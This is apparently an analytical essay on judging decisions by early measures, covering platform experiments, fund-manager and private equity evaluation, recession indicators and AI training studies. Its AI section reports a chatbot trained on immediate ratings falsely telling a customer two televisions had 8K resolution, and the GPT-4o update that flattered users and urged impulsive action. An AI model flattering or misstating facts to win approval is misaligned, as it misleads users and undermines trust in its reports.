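A long test can also change a decision when its effect has the same sign as the short test's. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, report an experiment on almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, a music service, that ran for 21 months from June 2014. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, were assigned different combinations of three, four or six interruptions an hour and one ad, two ads, or alternately one and two ads per interruption. A control group of 10% kept the existing schedule. Because Pandora sometimes had no suitable ad to play, the nine groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour.

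By the final month, each extra ad per hour had reduced listening by about 2.1%. The first month's effect in the table would have implied a loss of only about 0.6%, since one extra ad was a 28% increase over what the control group heard. If the extra revenue were worth as much to Pandora as 1% of listening, the ad would look profitable after one month and unprofitable by the final month. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off.

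How long an experiment needs to run depends on the outcome being measured, even on the same platform. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users. As in the earlier experiment, the effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, but the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

### The outcome's own early value

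The simplest marker is an early measurement of the final outcome, such as daily users in the second week as a marker of daily users after six months. Industry researchers call this an *autosurrogate*, and the workshop participants said it is often hard to improve on. One likely reason is that it reflects anything that has already made people use the service less, however the change caused it. A tumour scan, by contrast, misses deaths from a drug's effect on the heart.

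The early reading is usually the wrong size, so some analysts multiply it by a conversion factor. The participants said that a change in ranking on a social media platform can take about a month to reach half its full effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size along an exponential curve, the share it has reached after $t$ days is

$$1 - 2^{-t/30}$$

This gives about 15% on day 7, 28% on day 14 and 88% on day 90, so an analyst would multiply a day-7 effect by almost seven. Doing so also multiplies the noise by the same factor, and it cannot correct an estimate that has the wrong sign.

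An early measurement isn't always available. A one-week test can't measure what share of people use a service in a month, and travel bookings are so infrequent that a short test records few of them. The participants also distrusted early revenue as a predictor of later revenue, and they distrusted any early measurement of a new product or a radical redesign.

### Markers learned from behaviour and from experiments

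When the early reading isn't good enough, analysts can combine several markers. They can learn the weights from ordinary records, as a surrogate index does. But these weights can mislead, because people with more free time do more of everything, both early and late. Commenting may therefore predict later activity even if a change that gets users to comment more doesn't increase that activity.

Pandora's data allowed a direct test of this kind of reasoning, because the researchers could ignore the random groups and analyse the rest as ordinary records. People in some cities hear more ads because advertisers want to reach them, and those people may also listen less for unrelated reasons. Goli and colleagues tried several standard adjustments for such differences, but most estimates were biased. The ordinary records suggested that more ads would reduce the number of paying subscribers, but in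 the experiment more ads increased it, presumably because people paid to avoid them.

Companies can instead learn the weights from past experiments by fitting a line through their early and late effects, as medical researchers do to estimate a trial-level association. The workshop participants preferred this method where a company has enough long tests. It needs at least as many as there are markers, and many companies have too few. Two organisations that used weights from ordinary records said that their launch decisions generally matched the long-run results, though the participants warned that such checks often have little power to detect a problem. Biased weights can still rank good changes above bad ones.

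Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, used 196 experiments from DoorDash, a delivery company, to predict a change's effect on day 55 from its effects over the first 20 days. For each new test, they picked the past tests with the most similar early effects and fitted a line to only those. They chose this approach because both assumptions behind the surrogate index failed in the DoorDash data, and they report that it improved on competing methods. The method needs only the daily average effect from each test, so a company doesn't have to keep every user's records.

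### Why noise produces a false relationship

The early and late results of a test come from the same users, so they share noise. This noise distorts a line fitted through past experiments and can even give its slope the wrong sign. Shared noise can also inflate a trial-level correlation in medicine.

Let the true effects in test $i$ be $\alpha_i$ on the marker and $\beta_i$ on the outcome, and suppose the analyst sees $\alpha_i + e_i$ and $\beta_i + u_i$, where $e_i$ and $u_i$ are the chance errors. With many tests, the slope of the fitted line is

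$$\text{slope} = \lambda\, b + (1-\lambda)\, r, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha)}{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

Here $b = \mathrm{Cov}(\alpha,\beta)/\mathrm{Var}(\alpha)$ is the slope the analyst wants, which relates true effects on the outcome to true effects on the marker. The slope $r = \mathrm{Cov}(e,u)/\mathrm{Var}(e)$ describes the relationship between marker and outcome across users. If the true effects are small compared with the noise, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate is close to $r$, the user-level relationship the analyst was trying to avoid.

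Suppose people who click more also stay longer, with $r = 0.5$, but changes that raise clicks tend to drive people away, with $b = -0.2$. If the noise has three times the variance of the true effects, then $\lambda = 0.25$ and the slope is $0.25 \times (-0.2) + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.325$. Because the slope is positive, the company would wrongly conclude from its randomised experiments that clickbait keeps users. The many Netflix versions with no detectable effect suggest that small effects are common on platforms.

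Larger tests help because they reduce the noise, but adding more tests doesn't, because the errors are correlated in every one. An analyst can check for the problem by shuffling the labels that mark who received the change and fitting the line again. Shuffling removes the true effects, so any remaining slope comes from noise.

One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, which have the same true effects but independent errors. The analyst estimates the effect on the marker from the first half and the effect on the outcome from the second. In the example, each half has twice the noise variance of the full test, and the fitted slope is $-0.2 \times 1/7 \approx -0.03$. The slope now has the right sign, but noise in the marker has shrunk it towards zero.

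To recover $b$, the analyst can divide by a quantity that is free of noise:

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{marker effect in half 1},\ \text{outcome effect in half 2})}{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{marker effect in half 1},\ \text{marker effect in half 2})}$$

The denominator equals $\mathrm{Var}(\alpha)$ because the two halves share only the true effects. The shrunken slope is still the right one for forecasting from a marker reading as noisy as one half's. Splitting requires individual user records. It also requires many tests, because each half gives a less precise estimate than the whole.

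Other remedies include estimating and subtracting the noise, or using only the tests with the largest effects. The second option makes $\lambda$ larger but fits the line to unusual changes. A company can also ask, without fitting a line, which decision rule would have led to the best long-run results in its past tests.

### Limits

Weights learned from one kind of change may not suit another. The workshop participants generally agreed that a line fitted to notification tests could be very misleading for a change to the ranking of posts, and that old notification tests become a poor guide as notifications change. But at least one participant thought a broad measure could work across kinds of experiment. Both views may be right, depending on whether the changes work through the same mechanism, which medical researchers require before using a marker with a new drug.

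The long tests are also a selected sample. Teams usually end ordinary tests early when the effects are very large, good or bad, and companies keep long holdout groups mainly for their most important changes. Forecasting the long-term effect of a change with a large early effect therefore requires extrapolating beyond the data from the long tests. Those tests also include more good changes than bad ones, so forecasts of harm are the least tested.

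Some problems remain even with many tests. A permanent change keeps affecting users after the early measurement, so the early markers can't capture its whole effect. Companies also keep improving a feature during a long test, so the final result reflects several versions of the feature. A one-week test includes only the people who visit that week, who tend to be the most active users.

A marker can also stop working because people try to raise it directly. In one participant's example, a company finds across its past tests that a gain in activity on day 7 goes with a gain on day 60. A team that knows this can send everyone a notification every seven days, and activity on day 7 rises as people open the app to read it. Day 60 falls between the notifications of days 56 and 63, so the gain may have vanished by then, and Facebook's experience suggests that too many notifications can eventually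 reduce use. The past relationship was real, but it came from changes that weren't timed to the day of measurement. An auditor can check for this by measuring activity on days the team didn't know about, such as days 5 and 9, and by asking for a long-running comparison group on a few of the team's launches.

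## Judging investments before the returns are known

An investor who hires a fund manager gets one result a year, mostly due to luck, while an online platform can run hundreds of experiments and check its forecasts within months.

### How long skill takes to show

Investors usually compare a manager with a benchmark, such as an index of the whole stock market. The difference between the two returns is the manager's *excess return*. Suppose it averages $\alpha$ a year and varies from year to year with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The *information ratio* (IR) is $\alpha/\sigma$. If each year's luck is independent of the last, the average over $T$ years has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. The t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

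$$t = \frac{\alpha}{\sigma/\sqrt{T}} = \mathrm{IR}\,\sqrt{T}, \quad\text{so}\quad T = \left(\frac{t}{\mathrm{IR}}\right)^2$$

By convention, a t-statistic of 2 is enough to rule out luck. A manager with an information ratio of 0.5 needs $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$ years to reach it, and one with a ratio of 0.3 needs about 44.

Managers with an information ratio of 0.5 or more typically win the business in professional pitches, according to The Independent, a British newspaper. According to Index Fund Advisors' *Paradox of Skill*, the standard deviation of American share funds' excess returns is usually about 6%, so a manager who beats the market by 2% a year needs 36 years of returns to show statistically that the result is unlikely to be luck. The firm sells index investing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its arithmetic is right.

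A manager whose true ratio is 0.5 has only an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2 after 16 years, because bad luck lowers the measured ratio as often as good luck raises it. An 80% chance takes $(2.8/0.5)^2$, or about 31 years. Monthly figures don't help, because there are 12 times as many of them but the monthly ratio is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{12}$, and the two effects cancel.

Investors often look at about three years of a manager's record. If 100 of 1,000 managers have a true ratio of 0.5 and the other 900 have no skill, an investor who shortlists everyone with a measured ratio of at least 0.5 over three years will select about 50 of the skilled managers and 174 (about 19%) of the unskilled ones. Skilled managers make up 22% of the shortlist, compared with 10% of the original group, but nearly four in five of those shortlisted were just lucky. *Why No One Can Tell Who's Winning*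 reports a similar simulation of 100 managers over ten years, with ten programmed to outperform and ten to underperform. Standard statistical techniques could not detect skill at the levels that managers can realistically achieve.

### What happens when institutions hire on a short record

*The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) covers the hiring and firing decisions of 3,400 plan sponsors, the organisations that run pension plans and similar funds, between 1994 and 2003. The sponsors hired managers who had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but the excess returns disappeared after hiring. The managers they fired went on to earn excess returns that were mostly indistinguishable from zero and sometimes positive. Sponsors that replaced one manager with another would have done no worse by keeping the first.

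Goyal and Wahal claim only that fired managers and their replacements did equally well. The investment writer Swedroe overstates the result by listing their study among those finding that fired managers later did better. Sponsors who switched still paid the costs of switching and gained nothing on average. The finding doesn't prove that no manager has skill, because a successful manager may attract so much money that good investments run out, and returns after hiring would then fall even if the skill was real.

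The other criteria sponsors use to choose managers may be no better than past performance. *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2024) found that sponsors were more likely to hire managers they had connections to. These connections mattered about as much as past performance in hiring, and they did not lead to higher returns. Swedroe also cites a study by Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez that found no evidence that investment consultants' recommendations add value.

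Few sponsors would notice any of this, because they rarely track the returns of managers they have fired. In Financial Advisor's *Running with Scissors*, a retirement plan consultant said that tracking them was "a great idea, but I don't know anyone who does it." It would take little effort, since the managers usually continue to publish their returns. Without those figures, a sponsor can't tell whether its firing decisions did any good.

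### Why a private fund's early figures are low

Investors in a private equity fund have even less to go on, because nobody trades the companies it owns. They commonly look at three measures:

- The *multiple on paper* is the cash returned so far plus the estimated value of the remaining companies, divided by the money investors have paid in.
- The *cash multiple* leaves out the estimate and counts only cash returned.
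- The *internal rate of return* (IRR) is the yearly interest rate at which the payments in would have grown to match the cash paid out plus the remaining value. It depends on timing, so a quick sale raises it.

In this invented fund, investors pay in $40 million at the start, then $30 million after one year and $30 million after two. Each payment includes $2 million in fees. The fund returns $60 million in cash at the end of year 6 and sells everything else for $120 million at the end of year 10.

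| End of year | Paid in ($m) | Cash returned ($m) | Estimated value of the rest ($m) | Multiple on paper | Cash multiple | IRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 38 | 0.95 | 0 | −5% |
| 2 | 70 | 0 | 66 | 0.94 | 0 | −4% |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 130 | 1.30 | 0 | 9% |
| 7 | 100 | 60 | 120 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 10 | 100 | 180 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 8% |

The fund loses money on paper at first because investors have paid fees and the companies it has just bought are worth about what it paid. Investors call this early loss and the later recovery the J-curve. The fall in IRR from 11% to 8% in the last two rows has a different cause. The manager's estimate in year 7 was exactly right, but the sale took three more years.

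Because almost every young fund looks bad, investors rank each one against others raised in the same year. Managers whose funds rank in the best quarter market them as "top-quartile."

### How well interim figures predict final ones

A manager typically starts raising a new fund while the current one is still young, on average 3.5 years old according to PitchBook's *Predicting performance*. In the invented example, investors would have to decide whether to invest in the new fund before the current one had returned any cash.

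In *Has persistence persisted in private equity?*, Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues (2023) used the cash flows of American funds up to the end of 2020 to test how well those early rankings predict final ones. Of the buyout funds (those that buy whole companies) in the top quartile when their managers were raising the next fund, 54% finished there. About 21% of those in the bottom quartile at that point finished in the top half. If the early rankings had no predictive value, these shares would be 25% and 50%, so they do predict a fund's final ranking, though not reliably.

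But investors deciding on a new fund need to know how that fund will perform. For buyout funds raised after 2000, Harris and colleagues found that the previous fund's ranking at fundraising did not help predict the new fund's performance. The new fund reached the top quartile 24% of the time when the previous one was in the top quartile at fundraising, and 23% of the time when it was in the bottom quartile. The previous fund's final ranking was a better predictor, with rates of 34% and 14%, but investors could not have known it when they were deciding. In venture capital, which funds start-ups, the ranking at fundraising did help. The new fund reached the top quartile 30% of the time when the previous one ranked in the top quartile at that stage, and 13% of the time when it ranked in the bottom quartile.

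The bottom-quartile sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Only 39 of the 383 buyout funds followed a predecessor that was in the bottom quartile at the time, because managers avoid raising money when their figures are poor. Those who did raise money may have convinced investors with other evidence of skill, so they are probably better than typical managers with poor figures.

Early rankings also change a lot. Cambridge Associates' *Portfolio Benchmarking* studied 2,606 funds raised between 1995 and 2005 and found that they took six to eight years to settle into their final quartile. About half had been in all four quartiles along the way. Pantheon, a firm that invests in such funds, concludes in *Private Equity Performance* that final rankings emerge relatively early. Some of the disagreement may come from how settling is defined, since a fund near a quartile boundary can cross it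 several times while its return barely changes.

### Valuations around fundraising

A manager chooses when to raise a new fund and supplies the valuations for the current one, so an investor should expect the figures to look their best during fundraising. *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity* (Barber and Yasuda, 2015) found this pattern in a study of more than 800 American funds raised between 1993 and 2009. Buyout funds' rankings tended to peak about nine months before their managers finished raising money, and then to fall. A buyout manager whose current fund was in the top quartile raised a new one at 5.7 times the rate of a manager in the bottom quartile.

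Barber and Yasuda considered two explanations for why funds' reported performance peaks around fundraising. Managers may sell their best company and raise money straight afterwards, which involves no deception, or they may inflate the value of the companies they still own. If the timing of sales were the only cause, the peak would appear only in funds that had recently sold companies. It was clearest in those funds, but it also appeared among small, young or little-known managers who had sold few. After fundraising, the same managers marked down their holdings more often and by larger amounts.

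Brown, Gredil and Kaplan doubt that managers gain by inflating valuations. In their study of 2,071 funds, *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?* (2018), managers who exaggerated valuations were less likely to raise another fund. When managers failed to raise one, their current fund's performance clearly reversed late in its life, which suggests that investors had seen through the exaggeration. Conservative valuations and cash paid out helped managers more than high returns did. They also argue that tests based only on fund-level data can produce false signs of manipulation, because errors in the valuations are correlated with past cash flows.

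*Do Private Equity Managers Raise Funds on (Sur)real Returns?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) offers a third explanation, based on individual deals. It reports that strong early purchases gained value before fundraising, while weaker later ones lost value afterwards. The author found no inflated valuations and suggests that managers rush to spend leftover money before asking investors for more.

These studies disagree more about whether managers are honest than about what an investor should do. Whether a peak in reported performance comes from a well-timed sale, a run of good early deals or an inflated estimate, the figures in the sales pitch will on average be better than later ones. An investor can ask for figures at a date the manager didn't choose, such as every fund's ranking at exactly four years.

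### Paper gains and cash

The best recent evidence on valuations comes from MSCI's *When Buyout Marks Meet the Market* (2026), which compared managers' valuations with sale prices for buyouts around the world from 2012 to 2025. Just under 75% of companies sold for more than their valuation at the start of the quarter of sale. Because a buyer may already have made an offer by then, MSCI also used the valuation from one quarter earlier. Measured that way, 82% sold for more, and their median gain over that valuation was about 26%.

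The comparison covers only companies that managers chose to sell, and managers are probably quicker to sell when the offer beats the valuation. MSCI also counts a sale only when the cash received is at least 75% of the company's value at the start of the quarter, so a company that sold for half its valuation would not be in the data. This exclusion makes managers look more cautious than they are. Among companies held for ten years or more, only 68% sold above the earlier valuation, compared with 87% of those held for less than five.

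MSCI adds that managers undervalue their winners and overvalue their laggards. But it identifies winners by their final return, which includes the sale price, so a company that sold for far more than its valuation is more likely to count as a winner. The pattern would therefore appear to some extent even if managers made the same errors with every company. *Interim Valuations, Predictability, and Outcomes in Private Equity*, by Ercan, Kaplan and Strebulaev, avoids this problem by sorting investments by what investors could see at the time. Investments with higher valuations tended to have lower returns from then on. So did those whose valuations had stayed unchanged for long periods or had fallen repeatedly, particularly in buyout funds. These signs were useful as early as the first year, which makes a valuation's history a better marker of later returns than its latest value.

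Sales have also been slow. PitchBook's *Q3 2025 Quantitative Perspectives* (2025) describes a persistently "sluggish exit environment", so more of investors' gains stay on paper for longer. Even a completed sale may be a weak test of value. *Private Equity's Accountability Deficit* (2026) argues that managers increasingly sell to other private equity firms, or to new funds that they run themselves, and that both sides of these sales may benefit from a high price. Investors who leave do receive cash, but the price is weaker evidence of value than one paid by an unconnected buyer.

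The study that Swedroe summarises in *Predicting Outperformance in Private Assets* recommends that investors rely only on funds that have returned most of their money. But such a fund is often ten years old, and the people who chose its companies may have left.

### The leading index and its recession signal

Forecasters of the whole economy have the same difficulty, with even fewer results to learn from. The best-known American leading indicator is the Leading Economic Index, published by a business research group, The Conference Board (2026). It combines ten monthly measures:

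- average weekly hours in manufacturing, and new claims for unemployment insurance;
- new orders for consumer goods, new orders for capital goods, and a survey of purchasing managers about new orders;
- building permits for homes, and consumers' expectations for business conditions;
- share prices, an index of credit conditions, and the interest rate spread, which is the ten-year Treasury yield minus the Federal Reserve's overnight rate.

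Some of these measures fluctuate far more than others, so the Conference Board scales each monthly change by how volatile that measure usually is, adds the changes together and adjusts the trend. According to the Conference Board, the index turns about seven months before the economy does.

One bad month in the Leading Economic Index (LEI) means little, so The Conference Board signals a recession only when two conditions hold at once. According to its *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in November*, from December 2023, the index must have fallen over six months by more than a threshold (4.4% at an annual rate at the time), and most of its ten measures must have weakened.

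Some forecasters also follow the interest rate spread on its own. Long-term rates are usually higher than short-term ones. When they are lower, the yield curve is "inverted", usually because investors expect the central bank to cut rates in a slowdown. Every American recession since 1969 came after an inversion. The curve inverted again in 2022 and stayed that way for about two years. The leading index also signalled recession through most of 2023, but the spread is part of that index, so the two warnings were not independent.

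No recession followed. The index signaled a recession again in 2025, and in the third quarter of that year the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.4%, according to The Conference Board. In July 2026 the index's six-month growth rate turned positive for the first time in over four years. By October 2026, The Conference Board was forecasting growth of 2.2% for the year, according to RISMedia's *Forward-Looking Indicators Stay Flat in September* (2026).

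The false alarms have plausible explanations. The Federal Reserve had raised rates above 5% to bring inflation down, so investors could expect cuts once inflation fell, with or without a recession. Half of the index's ten measures concern manufacturing, orders or home building, so it may poorly capture the investment in AI infrastructure, data centres and energy that The Conference Board credited in May 2026 with supporting growth. Both explanations describe a failure of comparability, but people thought of them after the expected recession had not occurred.

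### Why a handful of recessions cannot validate an index

The United States has had eight recessions since 1969. Suppose an indicator gave eight signals and a recession followed each one. An indicator that is right only 69% of the time would still be right eight times in a row about 5% of the time. If the ninth signal is a false alarm, any true rate from 57% to over 99% is plausible by the same standard. The yield curve's failure in 2022–24 therefore doesn't show that it is useless, any more than its earlier successes showed that it was reliable. More than 50 years of monthly data still contain only eight recessions, so they don't help, for the same reason that monthly returns don't help to judge a manager.

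Searching for good indicators makes the problem worse. If analysts test 1,000 worthless rules against eight recessions, and each rule has an even chance of being right about any one of them, about four rules will be right about all eight. Researchers then publish those four. An indicator can also be right by accident. The yield curve inverted in 2019 and a recession came in 2020, but a pandemic that no bond investor had foreseen caused it.

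Revisions also make the rule harder to test. The Conference Board dated the latest recession signal to August 2025 in its release for December 2025, but to September 2025 in its release for March 2026. The Board updates the last six months of figures throughout the year and recomputes the whole history once a year. An auditor who tests the rule on today's figures is using numbers that nobody had at the time, so the first published figures are the ones to keep.

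### Milestones fixed in advance

An investor can judge a decision sooner by naming at the outset an early event to expect if the decision is right. For a start-up this is often the next funding round, which typically comes within a year or two. New investors commit their clients' money at that round's price, so the price is better evidence of the company's value than the existing investor's estimate.

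Suppose that 50 of every 100 start-ups raise another round, that 10 of those 50 eventually make a large profit, and that only 1 of the other 50 does. Companies that raise a round are then ten times as likely to make a large profit as those that don't, but four in five of them still won't. The milestone is more useful for judging the investor, and it provides evidence in two years instead of sixteen. If 20 of an investor's 30 companies raise a round when half normally would, luck alone would produce a result that good only about 5% of the time.

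A later funding round is evidence that the investor can pick companies that other investors will want to fund. It doesn't show that those companies will make money, particularly in a boom, when weak companies raise money easily. A start-up can also manage its results to secure the round, for example by offering discounts to increase revenue just beforehand. Barber and Yasuda note that venture funds often sharply raise their valuation of a company when it takes in new money, so an investor who counts both the round and the higher valuation counts one event twice.

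### Judging the reasons apart from the result

A sound investment with a 60% chance of success fails four times in ten, so one result is weak evidence of the quality of the decision. An evaluator can examine the investor's reasons straight away. For example, an investor might buy a chain of bakeries because she expects new ovens to cut costs by 10% within two years. If costs don't fall but profits double because a rival closes, her reasoning was wrong even though the return is excellent.

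To make such a check possible, the investor writes down each claim before buying, with its probability and the date when it can be checked. Someone who doesn't know the result then grades the argument, because a grader who knows the investment succeeded will tend to find the reasons for it convincing. When the dates arrive, another person records which claims came true.

Claims accumulate much faster than returns. Suppose an investor makes 50 claims in a year and gives each a 70% chance. If only 25 come true, about three standard deviations below the expected 35, that is strong evidence of overconfidence after one year. The evidence is weaker if the claims depend on each other, for example if a recession would make all 50 fail.

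The main limitation is that true claims don't guarantee a profit. If everyone knows that new ovens cut costs, the seller has already included the savings in the price. The investor has to be right about something that others are wrong about, so each claim should include an estimate of what the seller or the market believes. People can also write persuasive reasons for bad decisions, and the same problem arises when supervising an AI's reasoning.

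Some evidence suggests that written material contains information the numbers don't. Fernández Tamayo, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Would I lie to you?*, collected more than 25,000 reports by private equity managers on individual deals and found that the written parts offered insights beyond the reported valuations. But managers wrote those reports after buying the companies, so the study doesn't show that grading the reasons for an investment in advance would help investors choose better ones.

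### Market prices as forecasts

A share price can be read as a forecast by people who lose money if they are wrong, and it responds to a decision within minutes. If a company worth $10 billion announces a new factory and its shares fall 3% while the market is flat, investors have in effect judged that the factory will destroy about $300 million of value. A board can use the drop as an early warning.

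One price move is still a noisy measure. If the shares normally move by 2% a day, a fall of 3% is only 1.5 standard deviations. Investors may also know less than the board about the factory, or the announcement may have made them worry about something else, such as falling demand for the company's older products. Averaging over many similar announcements reduces the noise and can show whether investors generally expect factories of this kind to be worth their cost, but not whether they are right about this one.

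Prices are least useful for judging people whose job is to find mispriced investments. A manager who buys a share at $50 is claiming that it is worth more, so the $50 price can't be evidence for or against that claim. Later prices can provide evidence, but relying on them brings back the 16-year wait.

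## How short-run measures of AI decisions compare with later outcomes

Many decisions made by AI systems produce results much sooner than investments do. A shopper finds out within days whether the television a chatbot recommended meets her needs, and a computer game can finish in an afternoon. Most of the good comparisons between early scores and eventual results come from simulations, where the result is exact but nobody has anything at stake. The best real-world comparison, a trial of breast cancer screening, took more than four years and still hasn't reached the final outcome.

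### Ratings before and after the consequences

Companies train chatbots partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare answers and training adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Raters usually judge an answer right after reading it, so a rating of advice is partly a forecast of how the advice will turn out.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested that forecast in a simulated shop. Only the chatbot can see the table of product features, so a customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, has to ask about it. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying an item that meets it scores the lowest qualifying price divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1.

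The researchers trained two versions of the same small model, using a larger model to play the customers. One version learned from ratings the simulated customers gave as soon as the conversation ended, and the other from ratings they gave after finding out whether the purchase met their requirement. Then 200 people shopped, half with each version. They rated the chatbot immediately after deciding, and again after those who had bought something learned whether it was what they needed.

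| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two versions' immediate ratings differed by 0.05, a gap that chance could easily produce with groups of 100. But on average, people who used the first version did worse than if they had bought nothing. One model trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

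Among people who used the hindsight-trained version of Liang and colleagues' model, higher immediate ratings went with better purchases, but among the other users there was no detectable relationship. The shop and the rating scale were the same for everyone, so whether immediate ratings indicated purchase quality depended on how the model was trained.

The participants didn't spend their own money or live with the television, so the second rating measures only a mild form of regret. The outcome was also a single fact in a table, which made it easy to simulate. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes needn't be accurate, because the chatbot's words can't influence them and it gains nothing by exaggerating. That removes the reward for flattery, but a simulator can still be wrong about the world. For career advice, a simulated outcome ten years later would itself be a forecast, and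 it could fail in the same ways as a surrogate index.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the launch, the company's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and users in a small randomised test seemed to like the new version. Some staff who tested the model by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because the users had responded well.

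The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

Part of the explanation is that none of the tests required for a launch tracked flattery. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI's randomised tests measure the same clicks. A model that has learned to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval, whether or not its answers have improved. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, reproduces an earlier statement in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

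The case is weaker evidence about long-run outcomes than its fame suggests. OpenAI published no figures from the randomised test. The "later result" was another short-run measurement, collected from many more users over a few days, and it doesn't show how the advice affected anyone's life. The case also doesn't show that testers' hunches are better than metrics, because nobody outside the company knows how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out fine. OpenAI has nevertheless committed to blocking launches on such doubts even when the randomised tests look good.

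AI companies rarely find out what a conversation led to. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that companies should offer at least one mode optimised for long-term well-being, and measure that mode by delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. They cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily took personal advice from AI but their well-being did not improve. If that result holds up, whether people follow the advice is a poor measure of its quality.

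### The score in the middle of a game

Games let researchers measure how often an early score is a misleading guide to the final result. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) studies Freeciv, a free computer game in which players build a civilisation over many turns. The game keeps a running score based on factors such as population, technology and monuments. The marker is the current score, and the final outcome is the score when the game ends at turn 120.

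Liu and colleagues saved positions from 40 playthroughs of one game. The game's built-in players then finished the game eight times from each position, and the researchers treated the average final score as the position's true value. They compared pairs of positions from different playthroughs, at most ten turns apart, and kept only the pairs whose true values clearly differed. In 26% of these pairs, which they call scoreboard traps, the position with the higher current score had the lower true value. They repeated the test, with small changes, for seven other games.

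| Game | Visible score | Pairs in which the leader ends up behind |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race | 8% |
| Catan | Public victory points | 14% |
| Chess | Value of the pieces | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points so far | 18% |
| Freeciv | Running score | 26% |
| 2048 | Running score | 31% |
| Go, on a small board | Area held | 39% |
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |

In Othello, the position with fewer discs is the better bet of the two. In Freeciv, 55% of pairs from the opening tenth of the game are traps, compared with 8% from the closing tenth. One reason is that a player who spends early on growth has a lower score at first. Current scores also predicted final scores less well in longer games. The correlation was 0.81 in 60-turn games and 0.12 in 80-turn games, though this comparison used only ten games of each length.

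#### AI judges

Liu and colleagues asked six language models which of two positions would end better. On trap pairs, where the position with the better score ends worse, the models were right 26% to 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Any judge that gives weight to the score will do badly on these pairs, so accuracy on all pairs is a fairer test. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, was right on 34% of trap pairs and 82% of the others, or about 70% overall if 26% of pairs are traps. That is worse than always choosing the position with the better score, which would be right 74% of the time. Telling the models that scores can mislead raised their accuracy on trap pairs only slightly, to between 32% and 38%.

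A much smaller model did better after training on 10,800 pairs with the replayed results as the answers. It was right on 78% of trap pairs and 88% of the others, or about 85% overall by the same arithmetic. In a separate comparison on identical pairs, a judge trained on replayed results got 61% of traps right, while one trained on the opinions of a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 39%. The advantage of training on replayed results shrank under game rules the judge had never seen, where it got 59% of traps right.

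Unlike a clinical trial, a saved game lets a researcher play the same position forward under both decisions, as often as needed. However, each decision's true value depends on who plays the rest of the game, because a position that is strong for the built-in players may be weak for an AI with a different style.

#### From a better judge to a better player

The researchers then used the judge to train an AI player. With 80 turns left to play, training on the judge's assessments improved the final score by 8.9 points. Training on the final score alone improved it by 5.0 points, and training on the current score improved it by 0.8.

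Over the full 120 turns, the mid-game advantage nearly disappeared. The best player, trained on a mixture of the final score and the judge's opinions, averaged 23.35 points, compared with 23.29 for a player trained on the current score and 21.30 for one trained on the judge alone. Early in a game, the judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the final score, compared with 0.35 for the current score. The mid-game gain was therefore a misleading indicator of how good the finished player would be.

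### A simulated business

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026), a paper from Oro AI, describes a simulation in which an AI buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler every morning for 90 days. When it delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant orders less in the following weeks. After three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short, the wholesaler loses two-thirds of that customer's orders. The sales records also don't show what an empty shelf costs, because they don't include customers who found nothing to buy.

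Across 859 runs with 16 models, only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 a quarter. GPT-6 Astra did best with $7,749, and the weakest model lost $8,667. A scripted version of an expert buyer made $10,795.

Bansal and colleagues describe several early measures that failed to predict profit. In one experiment, they trained a model only to reorder onions and scored each morning's order on its own. The scores rose, but the value of the business after 90 days fell, though they don't say by how much. The score didn't account for the order's effects on the delivery fees and cash that onions share with other products, or for unsold stock getting older. Similarly, a drug can have effects that its surrogate marker doesn't capture.

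In another experiment, a model was trained to copy 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs. It did very well on the usual measure of next-action prediction, with its error on unseen examples falling from 0.499 to 0.273. But when the model ran the business from day 60, 17 of 24 attempts ended early because of mistakes such as malformed commands, and none of the 24 beat the run it had started from. Each run needs about a thousand predictions, so an error that matters little in a single prediction can end the run.

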